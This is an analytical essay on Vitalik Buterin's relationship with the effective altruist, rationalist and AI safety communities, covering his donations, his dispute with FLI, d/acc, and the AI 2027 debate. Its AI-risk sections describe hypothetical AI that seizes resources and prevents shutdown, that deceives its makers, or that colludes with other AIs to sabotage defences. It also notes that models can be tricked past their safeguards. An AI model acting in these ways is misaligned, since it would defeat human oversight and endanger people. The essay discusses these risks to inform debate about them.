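# Vitalik Buterin and the effective altruism, rationalist and AI safety communities

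## Buterin's ties to rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety groups

Vitalik Buterin (born 1994) is a Russian-born Canadian programmer and writer who co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is ether (ETH). A blockchain is a public record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, so its users don't need to trust any one bank or company. Buterin has followed writers in the rationalist community since his teens. He has given cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars to charities, a good part of it to effective altruist and AI safety groups. He has also publicly criticised some people in these communities, most sharply in 2026.

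### Three overlapping communities

The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a website that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009, and Slate Star Codex, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Its members write about how to weigh evidence, put numbers on uncertain beliefs and notice when they are fooling themselves. Danger from AI was a theme from the beginning. Yudkowsky had co-founded an institute in 2000 that came to work on it. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013, according to the EA Forum's entry on it.

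Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good, and acts on them. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Much of the early effort went into global health, where the best-known institution is GiveWell, which compares charities by how much good they do per dollar. Other effective altruists applied the same reasoning to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and many of them concluded that AI was the largest.

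AI safety is more a field of work than a movement. Its researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their makers or humanity intend (the problem of alignment), and its advocates press for laws and agreements. Many of them have no tie to effective altruism (EA) or rationalism, but the three groups' funding and people overlap heavily. The largest donor on MIRI's *Top Contributors* list is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to EA, with $15.9 million. Nolan and Forlini report that many effective altruists went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Other effective altruists lead groups that want those companies to stop. A person's tie to EA is therefore a poor guide to what they think should be done about AI.

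### What he took from them

In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice from an effective altruist (EA) standpoint, Buterin said he had absorbed effective altruism online, by reading LessWrong, Slate Star Codex and GiveWell. He contrasted this with the version people live out in person, which he trusts less. He said that in 2021 he "fully identified as EA".

Two ideas had lasted. The first is that a problem affecting a billion people matters about a thousand times more than one affecting a million. The second, which Buterin credited to Alexander and Yudkowsky, is that people should check their own certainty by acting in ways they would find acceptable from the opposing side.

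*Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) argues against Scott Alexander on whether safety-minded companies should race to build dangerous AI first, but in it Buterin also called Alexander one of his top five heroes since he was a teenager. He named "In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization" and "I Can Tolerate Anything Except the Outgroup" as favourites, and discussed a third essay, "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons", at more length. Alexander argues there that logical debate is an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, who in good conditions have the stronger evidence. He considers violence and emotional rhetoric symmetric because they serve either side equally well, so whoever relies on them wins only by coincidence.

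Buterin derives a second level of morality from this. Children learn that evil means putting selfish goals above other people's welfare. Adults also have to deal with opponents who sincerely believe that justice is on their side, and if most conflicts are like this, forcing one's own idea of justice on others does much the same damage as selfishness. His example is the dispute over how much data each Bitcoin block should hold, which ended with a breakaway currency, Bitcoin Cash. He had told 80,000 Hours that he always favoured larger blocks, but that the people who left to build them formed an angry and unpleasant community.

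In 2016 Buterin published an article urging researchers in cryptoeconomics and in existential risk to listen to each other more. Emerson Spartz later posted it to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, where it appears on the *Vitalik Buterin* page. Cryptoeconomics is the design of rules that keep a network working even though its participants are self-interested strangers. The designer cannot choose who joins, so the rules have to make cheating impossible or unprofitable. Buterin compares this to constraining a powerful AI. Both involve writing fairly simple rules in advance for intelligent agents that will have every opportunity to look for loopholes.

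Buterin later applied this method to quadratic funding, a scheme for dividing a pot of matching money among public projects that gives more to those with many separate supporters. He told 80,000 Hours that the mathematics is elegant but assumes that supporters do not collude, and that two people who put in enough money together can drain nearly the whole pot. His fix limits what attackers can take by capping the matching money that each pair of supporters can generate. An attacker who controls *k* identities controls roughly *k*²/2 pairs, so the theft cannot exceed *c* × *k*², where *c* is a constant that depends on the cap.

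It is less clear how far this applies to AI. Such rules depend on having many participants, most with modest resources and something to lose. A single superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work, might have no rivals to check it and no deposit to forfeit.

### The donations

Buterin's early giving in this area went to MIRI. The large sums came in 2021, from tokens he had never asked for. In August 2020 the pseudonymous founder of Shiba Inu, a "meme coin" named after a dog breed, said he had given Buterin half of all the coins (Fortune, 2021). The makers of similar coins did the same. The gifts were publicity, since they let the makers advertise that the founder of Ethereum held their coin. A bubble later made the tokens worth billions of dollars on paper, and in May 2021 Buterin began to sell them and give them away.

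The evidence for the individual gifts is uneven. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) confirms the exact dollar amount it received. Fight Aging!'s *Vitalik Buterin Donates More than $2 Million to the Methuselah Foundation* and two EA Forum threads, *Vitalik Buterin just donated USD54M in ETH to GiveWell* and *How Effective Altruists influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate*, give contemporary tallies of other gifts in ether. The sale proceeds of the Shiba Inu tokens are known mainly from Buterin himself, through the 2024 interview and a March 2026 post summarised in CoinDesk's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI policy war chest* (Malwa, 2026). The paper value of the largest AI-related gift comes from InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* profile.

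| Date | Recipient and its purpose | Gift | Value | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before May 2021 | MIRI: research on AI alignment | Several gifts, including to the 2017 fundraiser | Over $1 million | MIRI |
| May 2021 | GiveWell: cost-effective charities | 13,292 ETH | About $54 million | EA Forum thread |
| May 2021 | MIRI | 1,050 ETH | $4,378,159 | MIRI |
| May 2021 | Methuselah Foundation: longer healthy lives | 1,000 ETH, plus dog-themed tokens | About $4 million for the ether | Fight Aging! |
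| May 2021 | Charter Cities Institute: new cities with their own rules | 500 ETH | About $2 million | EA Forum thread |
| May 2021 | CryptoRelief: Covid relief in India | Shiba Inu tokens | $1 billion on paper, about $470 million realised | 80,000 Hours |
| 2021 | Future of Life Institute: existential risks | Shiba Inu tokens | $665.8 million on paper, about $500 million realised | InfluenceWatch, Malwa |

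The paper value of the tokens is their number multiplied by the latest price, but selling a large share of a thinly traded coin pushes the price down, so the proceeds are lower. Buterin expected the price to fall so far that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) would get only $10 million to $25 million for its tokens. It got at least twenty times that, about three quarters of the paper value. He had made a similar guess about CryptoRelief and was just as wrong. He therefore did not intend to give half a billion dollars to an AI safety group, and the size of the gift is poor evidence of how much he favoured that cause in 2021.

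When Buterin chose the size of his gifts, he gave more to global health than to AI safety. GiveWell received about twelve times as much ether as MIRI. He told 80,000 Hours that he had spread his giving that year across many causes, with the largest share going to global public health, and that he approaches charity as he approaches diets, by doing a moderate amount of everything that seems sane. More than half of the CryptoRelief money went to the Covid response and India's medical infrastructure. Another part paid for Balvi, his own programme of open research on airborne disease, which covers early detection, masks, home tests, air filters and long Covid. Through this work he came to know biodefence, which later became central to d/acc, his programme for speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack.

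Members of EA investment groups tried to persuade Buterin to donate the coins, writing to him and approaching people close to him. He donated less than two days after their discussions began. One participant, Greg Colbourn, said only that they "might well have had some influence". Buterin attributed the timing to the acute emergency in India and the risk that the coins could lose 90% of their value the next day. Both explanations are consistent with the dates, and he had already been giving to MIRI for years without being lobbied.

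His later publicly recorded gifts are smaller and more scattered. MIRI lists his total at $5,411,216, almost all of it from gifts made up to May 2021. He sent 64 ether, then worth about $147,000, to the Animal Welfare Fund, and index.vn's *Vitalik Buterin donates 64 ETH to the Animal Welfare Fund* reports that he urged others to do more for "our non-human cousins". FLI's Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI Existential Safety support doctoral and postdoctoral researchers who study how to keep AI from causing an existential catastrophe.

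### The Future of Life Institute and its largest donor

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, works on AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Its spending grew from about $17 million in 2024, according to the earlier edition of its *Finances*, to $46.2 million in 2025, according to the current edition. It raised little new money in either year and covered the rest of its spending from its endowment, which includes Buterin's gift. People online therefore began to connect him with the policies FLI promoted, and he responded on X on 13 March 2026.

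FLI had originally shown Buterin a plan that covered all the major existential risks, as well as work to promote peace and help people find out what is true. By his account in Malwa, it had since made cultural and political action its main method. He said FLI's reason was that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans across the board, is coming fast and someone has to counter the big AI companies' lobbying budgets. Buterin worries that putting large pools of money into coordinated politics easily produces results nobody intended, solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile".

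He gave the example of biosafety, where he said FLI mainly wants safeguards inside AI models and DNA-synthesis machines so that they refuse dangerous requests. But users can trick a model into ignoring its safeguards or retrain it to drop them. If the strategy relies only on refusals, each failure becomes an argument for stronger controls. In the post, which Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes at length, he says he thinks this leads first to a ban on open-source AI, then to support for one "good-guy AI company" that no one else may catch up with. He added that governments usually exempt their own security agencies from such rules, although those agencies are often a source of the danger. His argument still leaves room for safeguards as one layer of protection among several. His own recent funding, about $40 million according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances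 Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, is for a different layer, secure hardware and systems.

Despite his objections to FLI, Buterin praised the "pro-human AI declaration", which FLI supports, for bringing together conservatives, progressives and libertarians. He also welcomed FLI's research on how to stop AI from concentrating power. He had raised his objections with FLI privately several times before he posted them.

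FLI did not immediately reply to CoinDesk. On its *Finances* page, it calls the gift "unconditional" and says that its staff and five-member board decide policy and that Buterin has "no formal or informal role" in its decisions. FLI values the endowment because it lets the organisation refuse money from AI companies. Because the gift has no conditions, FLI is also independent of Buterin. The published accounts do not show whether Buterin is right about the change of direction. Grants to other charities made up 58% of spending in 2025, and media and outreach about 13%, but a grant can pay for either a laboratory or a campaign.

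The two sides agree about control. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* paraphrases Buterin as saying that his donation does not mean he endorses all of FLI's positions or claims a say in them. His name on a donor list is evidence of little more than that he once found a group's plans promising.

By then, Buterin had spent some years between those who want AI to advance quickly and those who do not. His 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", which introduced d/acc, won praise from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who is in the first camp, and from an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, which is in the second. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he had deliberately written the essay as a middle path and had tried hard to see the good in people. He said he had somehow become a "weird kind of diplomat", though one who represented no country and perhaps not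 even a blockchain. He found the work interesting, and he often felt "ideologically homeless".

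## What he shares with AI safety advocates, and why he proposes d/acc

Buterin (2023) defends technology at length in *My techno-optimism*. Life expectancy rose so steeply over the past century that the two world wars are only dips in the chart, and he thinks even a ten-year delay to progress would do enormous harm. But he makes an exception for AI, and his middle path starts from that exception, which most accelerationists reject.

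### Why he treats AI as an exception

Buterin thinks it may be wrong to compare AI with the printing press, the telephone or the aeroplane, as people who dismiss the danger usually do. Each of those inventions upset the existing order, and the opponents who predicted ruin were on balance wrong. But AI, he argues, is also a new kind of mind that could overtake humans and become the dominant species. The few precedents he lists are humans surpassing monkeys, multicellular life surpassing single cells, the origin of life and perhaps the Industrial Revolution. He told 80,000 Hours that AI had so far been a tool, but that it kept passing the tests people proposed as proof of human uniqueness, and that one has to extrapolate.

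Buterin explains how AI could cause disaster through instrumental convergence, a standard argument in AI safety. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interference, so almost any superintelligence would have a reason to take the resources humans use and make sure they can't stop it. Its makers could try to give it the goal of protecting humans, but nobody knows how to make that goal hold in situations they didn't foresee. A superintelligence that turned against humanity might leave no survivors, even on Mars, whereas a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would leave some communities able to rebuild. Buterin admits that this is a speculative argument with many steps, which he generally distrusts, but he takes it seriously because it has held up through more than a decade of scrutiny.

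In 2023 he put his p(doom), the probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable outcome, at about 10%. In early 2024 he told 80,000 Hours that it was 8% or 9%, mainly because AI seemed to have improved less in the previous year than in the year before that. That reason is less convincing now, so the number is weak evidence of what he currently believes. He was still worried in August 2025. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Warns of the Catastrophic Potential of Superintelligent AI* (2025) reports him saying that humanity is not good enough at aligning global values to ensure that a superintelligence benefits everyone.

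Rob Wiblin, whose own estimate is close to Buterin's, called a 10% risk almost the most inconvenient number possible. He argued that the benefits of faster AI would clearly outweigh a risk of one in a thousand, while carrying on at one in two would be crazy. Buterin compared this to Covid. He said everyone would have ignored a flu and shut down for a disease that killed 45% of its victims, but people fought over Covid because it fell in between.

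Survival alone would not be enough for Buterin either. He asked people to name a fictional future with superintelligence that they would want to live in, and the most common answer by far was Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which AIs called Minds run a comfortable civilisation. Buterin objects that the humans in it are pets. He doesn't believe in the *Star Trek* version, where people give the computers orders, because ships without humans would outcompete the rest and the computers might persuade people to free them. He compares this to being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, whom you could probably persuade to sign a paper releasing you.

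### The case for one controller, and his fear of it

Many people who share these worries conclude that very few actors should be allowed to build the most powerful AI. Buterin grants that they have good arguments. A single project has no rival to race against, so it can slow down. It can also have a working off switch, whereas in a world of many AIs, switching one off leaves the others running. Some go further and propose a "pivotal act", a single action by an AI that makes the world easier to defend and leaves humans in charge. A milder proposal is a multinational consortium, MAGIC, to develop the most advanced AI. Buterin thinks a successful MAGIC would naturally turn into a minimal world government.

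Buterin fears that nobody could escape such a government if it went bad. He cites the Chinese proverb "the sky is high and the emperor is far away". Despots have had limited reach and attention, so their opponents could regroup somewhere far away. Modern transport extended despots' reach, and AI could remove the limit on their attention. OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin worries that similar technology would let a 500-person elite, or a five-person board, hold down a country. Russian authorities have used facial recognition against protesters. A government with that tool can let a march go ahead and quietly visit the participants afterwards. Robot armies would also replace the soldiers who might refuse an order.

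A regime like that could last forever, which makes it an existential catastrophe by effective altruists' definition, so Buterin is weighing one existential risk against another. People who favour a world authority tend to picture a good one, so he asks which government they would get if they picked one at random to rule the world.

Buterin wrote that he sees too many plans to save the world that involve giving a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best. OpenAI's board was a recent example. It had five members and a mandate to put safety above profit. In November 2023 it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on the basis of secret information that it would not explain, and the staff sided with Altman.

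He also ran nine small polls on social media, asking whether people would rather see a single body monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start or see everyone wait ten years. The proposed monopolist was variously a company, a government or a multinational body. A majority chose delay every time, and in seven polls by at least two to one. Followers of Ethereum's co-founder are not a random sample, and I would expect them to dislike monopolies more than most people do. Buterin concluded that licensing schemes may be unpopular because they leave a few firms in control of the technology. He wondered whether banning extremely advanced AI research, and requiring all other AI research to be open source, might win more support. That idea is closer to the views of people who want to stop AI than to those of people who want to supervise it.

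### Why rival AIs may not stay level

Opponents of central control usually prefer polytheistic AI, a world of many AIs held by many people, companies and countries, with none dominant. Buterin likes the aim but doubts the balance would last. He told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further ahead. The worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by a hundred, because whoever makes it can use it to make the next one first.

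In an example with invented numbers, two AIs start with capabilities of 1.1 and 1.0. In one scenario, both double every year. In the other, each grows at a rate equal to the square of its capability (dx/dt = x²), because a more capable AI is also better at improving itself. An AI that starts at x₀ then reaches x₀/(1 − x₀t) after t years.

| Years | Doubling yearly | Ratio | Growing as x² | Ratio |
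| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.10 and 1.00 | 1.1 | 1.10 and 1.00 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 and 1.41 | 1.1 | 2.44 and 2.00 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.92 and 1.74 | 1.1 | 9.17 and 5.00 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.05 and 1.87 | 1.1 | 110 and 10 | 11 |

For most of the year, the ratio is similar in both worlds. Soon after the last row, the leader's value becomes infinite under the formula. No real system can reach infinity, so a shortage of chips or electricity would have to slow the leader at some point. The question is how big the lead would be by then. More generally, if growth follows dx/dt = xᵖ, the ratio grows when p is above 1 and shrinks when p is below 1. The formula leaves out copying and theft, which also help the laggard.

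Buterin's other evidence comes from Ethereum, where he and others have worked for years to prevent any one program, company or region from dominating the network. They have partly succeeded. The share of Prysm, the most popular program for running the network, fell from above 70% to under 45%. But this took deliberate, coordinated effort, and he argues that humans won't be able to push back once AIs are more powerful than they are. Even if superintelligences reached a stable balance with each other, he thinks humans would be left as pets.

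### Defensive acceleration

Buterin therefore wanted a way to handle dangerous technology without depending on a trusted ruler or a lasting balance between AIs. He proposed d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. Under d/acc, a technology has to favour defence over attack without giving more power to a central authority.

He thinks the balance between attack and defence shapes politics. Switzerland could devolve power to its cantons and settle big questions by referendum partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, people fight until the strongest side takes control, or they accept a protector who stays in power permanently.

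One of Buterin's own failed experiments also supports the case for d/acc. Gitcoin Grants, which used quadratic funding to support Ethereum projects, let people reward projects they thought useful but gave them no way to object to harmful ones. For the fifth round, Buterin proposed negative contributions, which would let anyone pay $1 to reduce what a project received. Many people hated the idea. He concluded that decentralised groups are much better at rewarding than at punishing, which is why even democratic organisations often leave punishment to a central board. Good defences reduce the need for punishment. If vaccines arrive quickly, for example, nobody has to punish superspreaders.

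Buterin sorts defensive technology into four kinds:

- Physical defence on a large scale, which includes infrastructure that keeps working in a crisis. Starlink's satellites kept Ukraine connected during the war.
- Biological defence, such as filtering indoor air so that airborne diseases spread less, whether they are natural or engineered.
- Cyber defence, for attacks where everyone can agree who the attacker is. With a zero-knowledge proof, a person can show that they hold a valid passport from some country without revealing which citizen they are.
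- Info defence, for cases where people disagree about who is attacking. Community Notes on X attaches corrections to posts when users from across the political spectrum approve of them.

Buterin admits that the boundaries between the categories are not always clear. He is particularly uneasy about weapons, even those that help a country under attack, because people who are enthusiastic about them must assume that the leading military power will be on the right side both now and in the future.

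Buterin presented d/acc to both effective altruists and supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc) as a version of what they already believed. He told e/acc supporters, who think all technology should advance as fast as possible, that d/acc was a more selective subspecies of their view. He told effective altruists that it was a rebranding of differential technology development, an idea from their own literature that calls for advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. He mainly added a condition against concentrating power. A perfect pandemic defense under one government's control would count as progress under differential technology development, but it would fail that half of Buterin's test.

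Buterin also had a practical reason for the d/acc framing. He thought AI safety advocates mainly told developers to stop, while e/acc supporters told them they were already heroes. He wanted to give developers something profitable and useful to build. At least one investor, the startup incubator Entrepreneur First, took up the idea. After the essay came out, it launched a programme for defensive companies, with an option to invest $250,000 in each.

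Fortune (2023) presented *My techno-optimism* as a response to Marc Andreessen's manifesto of the month before. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, valued the essay for bringing together ideas that people often think are in tension, instead of just telling everyone to stop or to go faster. Oliver Habryka (2023), who runs LessWrong, introduced the essay there by saying that much of it resonated with him but that he had conflicting feelings about creating social movements and ideologies like this. His worry is fair, since the programme has a catchy name and tries to include everyone from libertarians to public health advocates. Praise from both sides could also mean that Buterin had avoided the question that divides them, whether anyone should slow AI down. He later conceded that the essay had offered little on this beyond "vague appeals" not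 to build risky kinds of superintelligence.

### Merging with the machines

None of the four kinds of defence stops humans from becoming AI's pets, so Buterin proposes that people gradually merge with AI. The first step would be tools that keep a person involved throughout, such as an image editor in which artist and AI revise a picture together. Brain-computer interfaces would then cut the delay between human and machine from seconds to milliseconds, and people might eventually upload their minds to computers. He thinks this could also make AI safer, because humans would give feedback at every step and have less reason to leave high-level planning to the machine.

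Wiblin told 80,000 Hours listeners that he suspected this was a vain hope. He may be right, by the logic of Buterin's own case against *Star Trek*. If competition favours ships without human captains, it should also favour AIs without human brains attached, unless the brain contributes something the AI lacks, and a faster connection doesn't change that. Buterin presents merging as the most natural option for a future that is both superintelligent and human, but this compares merging with the alternatives more than it proves merging can work. He recognises the danger of technology that reads and writes thoughts, and would like a security-minded open-source movement to lead the work rather than closed companies.

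### What if there are only five years?

Buterin's optimism rests partly on a pattern in which one generation of technology causes a problem and the next fixes it. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and cities cleaned up their smog. But those harms built up slowly and left people alive to respond. A first attempt can also go wrong in ways its designers never considered. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The bomb's designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Defences against superintelligence would have to be ready beforehand.

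That takes time, and critics in AI safety told Buterin there wasn't enough. They argued that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, speeding up good technologies isn't enough, and governments must also slow down the bad ones. In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) called this the most compelling argument against his original essay and set out what he would support if it were right.

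His milder proposal is legal liability. He would start with users, since they decide what an AI does, and this would encourage developers to build what he calls "mecha suits for the human mind" instead of independent agents. Because some users are poor or anonymous, he would hold the companies that build AI or offer it as a service liable too. He also suggests liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give a power company, for example, a reason to secure its network. Liability wouldn't depend on today's technology, as he thought SB-1047, a Californian bill covering models above a certain training cost, did. But courts can only award damages after the harm is done, which would be too late if humanity were extinct. Buterin notes that liability also wouldn't restrain militaries, which he considers the most likely source of an AI disaster.

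If Buterin became convinced that something stronger was needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that lets it keep running only if it receives weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for all devices or none, so nobody could exempt their own army. Consumer laptops would be unaffected.

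This is a form of central control, and each of the three bodies would have a veto over most of the world's AI. But they could only stop everyone's machines at once, including their own. For Buterin, this separates the scheme from proposals that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then dictate terms to China. A country could still cheat by making its own chips without the lock, so the plan needs inspections and a good deal of cooperation.

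He still favoured this approach in March 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause on AI data centres. Basu (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*, reported that Buterin preferred the ability to cut computing power by 90–99%, and worried that limits on large sites could harm smaller, decentralised ones. He regards both liability and the hardware pause as stopgaps, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. The delay is therefore useful only if people use it to build defences.

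### The argument over AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, a scenario in which a company builds superhuman AI by 2027. In one of its two endings, the AI deceives its makers and kills everyone by 2030. Buterin replied that July, and Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the reply on LessWrong with comments as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin expected slower progress, but he accepted the timeline for the sake of argument and disputed the ending in which everyone dies. He thought it far from certain that even a superintelligence could wipe out humanity with a bioweapon, hacking or persuasion.

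His main point was that the scenario gives the attacker miraculous technology but leaves the defenders with today's. If the strongest AI could cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he argued, the second strongest could put sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings. He wanted defences that "armor the sheep" rather than hunt down the wolves through universal surveillance, because a powerful AI could take over the surveillance system and turn it on the people it was meant to protect. He also wanted individuals to have AIs that are loyal to them and run on their own devices. Even with these defences, he said, a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous.

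Kokotajlo answered that society deals with murder by catching murderers, because it can't put everyone in body armour, and that with superintelligence the most powerful AIs have to be trustworthy. By the time Buterin's defences are needed, he said, the leading AIs may all be misaligned and working together. Those AIs would design the defences and could leave out whatever would stop them. Abram Demski, another commenter, made much the same objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not yet read the piece, asked why, if defence is supposed to keep pace, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

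Tom Davidson was more hopeful. He suggested that a company could ask human experts for their fifty best defensive projects and compare them with its AI's list, since a glaring omission by the AI would be evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what an omission meant. Davidson also thought that a rival six months behind could still protect people, because an attacker would need years to build its factories. Kokotajlo feared that six months was too long.

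I find Buterin's position hardest to defend where it meets his own earlier argument.

In 2023 Buterin doubted that competing AIs would stay close in capability, yet his reply to AI 2027 depends on a second AI that is nearly as strong as the leading one and on humanity's side. The two views are consistent only if defenders can protect themselves with much weaker AI. That may be true for defenses such as air filters, but it is harder to believe for defenses against persuasion.

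The two men agree more on what to do. Kokotajlo agreed that building one dominant AI and hoping it is aligned is a dangerous plan, and that hostility to open source becomes riskier if Buterin is right. He wants international coordination over AI, which he compared to the UN Security Council. He also challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario up to 2035, and predicted that he would struggle to explain who builds the defences in time.

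Buterin continued developing the theme in May 2026, when he discussed "sanctuary technology", systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom, in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026). In July, according to RT en Español's *Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios* (2026), he described two opposing positions on AI and attributed their disagreement to very different assumptions about how fast and how far the technology will advance.

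## His objections to reasoning that overrides moral rules

Buterin thinks many intelligent people, including some in EA and AI safety, go wrong by concluding that almost anything is justified to prevent AI from killing everyone. He shares the belief that AI might kill everyone, which can easily lead to that conclusion.

### The case for doing whatever helps most

The reasoning he distrusts starts from ideas that most people accept to some degree. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, counting everyone's equally. Longtermism is the view that people in the far future matter too, and that protecting their prospects should be a priority now. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research group Forethought, discusses the strong form of longtermism, in which the most important feature of today's most important decisions is their effect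 on the far future.

In an introduction to longtermism, 80,000 Hours imagines 8 billion people living in each century for the next 500 million years. That makes forty quadrillion people, five million times as many as are alive now. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. By that method, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth forty billion lives.

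If this is right, a talented person who settles for a harmless career looks negligent. Money pays for research, influence can change laws, and an employee of an AI company might stop a reckless release. Someone who refuses the job to keep a clear conscience leaves the decision to people who worry less, and everyone else is worse off. Most people would also lie to a murderer to save a family, so they already agree that consequences sometimes justify breaking a moral rule.

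Sam Bankman-Fried was the best-known person to live by this reasoning. William MacAskill suggested that he could do the most good by earning as much money as possible and giving it away. Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and became one of EA's largest donors. FTX collapsed in November 2022 because it had passed customers' deposits to his trading firm, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

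### The EA he read about and the EA people practise

At the end of the 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked Buterin what he now thought of effective altruism. Buterin replied that the ideas and the people were very different. He had often defended EA against its critics online. When he looked more closely at a couple of these arguments, he found that the critics were objecting to the more intense EA that people practise in person, not the version he had absorbed online.

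His first example was Bankman-Fried. Buterin said that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander had both explicitly warned in writing against breaking ordinary moral rules because one is convinced of being right. Buterin had absorbed that warning, so he didn't recognise Bankman-Fried's version of EA as his own.

He also recalled that, ten years earlier, effective altruists thought they should stay out of politics. They reasoned that if 10,000 people campaign for a policy and 10,000 against it, they cancel each other out and produce only arguments and bad feeling, so it is better to donate bednets. Critics complained at the time that EA neglected systemic change. Bankman-Fried then spent heavily on political donations and apparently broke many rules in doing so. Buterin called this systemic change of a "unilateral and awful" kind. The old argument against politics holds only if both sides are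 about equally strong, however. A cause with few organised supporters may gain a lot from a few more.

His last example was the heavy focus on AI, which he associated more with Berkeley than with the internet. He pointed out that GiveWell still exists.

Buterin then distinguished between two situations that call for different moralities. In the first, almost anything a person does will help. Bednets are an example, and it makes sense to send them to the poorest places on Earth, where each dollar helps most. In the second, it's easy to cause harm by accident and hard to tell whether the overall effect is positive. In that situation he saw wisdom in the conservative ideal of looking after one's own family and country, because people make fewer mistakes in places they understand. AI safety work seems to belong in the second situation, since it could either prevent a catastrophe or hasten one,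 though Buterin did not say where he would place it.

Buterin said he still believed "the milder internet version" of EA and its core ideas, such as the importance of scale, but that it was very easy to take them too far. He cautioned even AI safety people against assuming that being right entitles them to do things they would not accept from anyone else. He thought Bankman-Fried had made that mistake, and that the people involved in the crisis at OpenAI probably had too. He still held to the principle behind this warning in November 2026, when he traced it to the Golden Rule and Kant.

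Online and in-person EA are less separate than Buterin suggests. The advice to earn money in order to give it away was on a public website. Yudkowsky and Alexander published their warnings, but the people who supplied the premises that Bankman-Fried acted on also published their views.

### Galaxy brain resistance

"Galaxy brain" is internet slang for reasoning so clever that it ends in absurdity. Buterin's *Galaxy brain resistance* (2025) proposes judging a style of argument by how hard it is to abuse it to defend something you had already decided on for other reasons. An argument that could support any conclusion gives no reason to believe a particular one. Buterin compares his test to falsifiability, the requirement that a scientific theory rule something out.

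In his most extreme example, someone proposes to get rid of an ethnic minority completely. The speaker says it would be a grim one-time act, but if the economy then grew even half a percentage point faster, the country would be twelve times richer in 500 years than it would otherwise have been. The arithmetic is right, since 1.005 to the power of 500 is about 12. Buterin thinks it is more realistic to notice that the speaker hated the minority first and found the argument afterwards than to look for a false premise, as a philosopher would. The argument helps the speaker silence their own better judgement, and it attracts intelligent people who would not have joined out of hatred alone.

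Longtermism does badly on this test because one can tell an appealing story in which almost any action leads to almost any distant result. When interest rates are low, investors can wait longer for profits, and they put a lot of money into projects with such stories. One example is Dentacoin, a blockchain project for the world's dentists, which was once worth over $1.8 billion. Buterin still hesitates to criticise longtermism because he thinks the long term is important. Nobody would build a road without considering it, and Ethereum's developers don't rewrite the blockchain whenever a hacker robs someone, because helping that one victim would permanently damage the network's credibility.

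He also objects to inevitabilism, the argument that one should help something along because it will happen anyway. His example is a post in which Mechanize, a company working to automate all labour, argued that full automation is coming and that people should hasten it. Buterin gives three replies. First, AI depends on unusually few people and companies, so progress would slow down if one stopped. Second, people follow examples, so a refusal can encourage others to refuse. Third, a company has options besides carrying on or shutting down, and Mechanize could build tools that automate part of a job and keep a human in charge.

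Two other patterns are common in AI safety: gathering power to use it well, and staying inside a harmful organisation to improve it. Both fail the test because people with selfish motives can justify them in the same way. People who want power for its own sake also say they will use it well, and an employee who stays for the salary can claim to be staying to prevent a disaster. Some people who give these explanations are telling the truth, but the explanations don't help anyone, including the speaker, work out who is.

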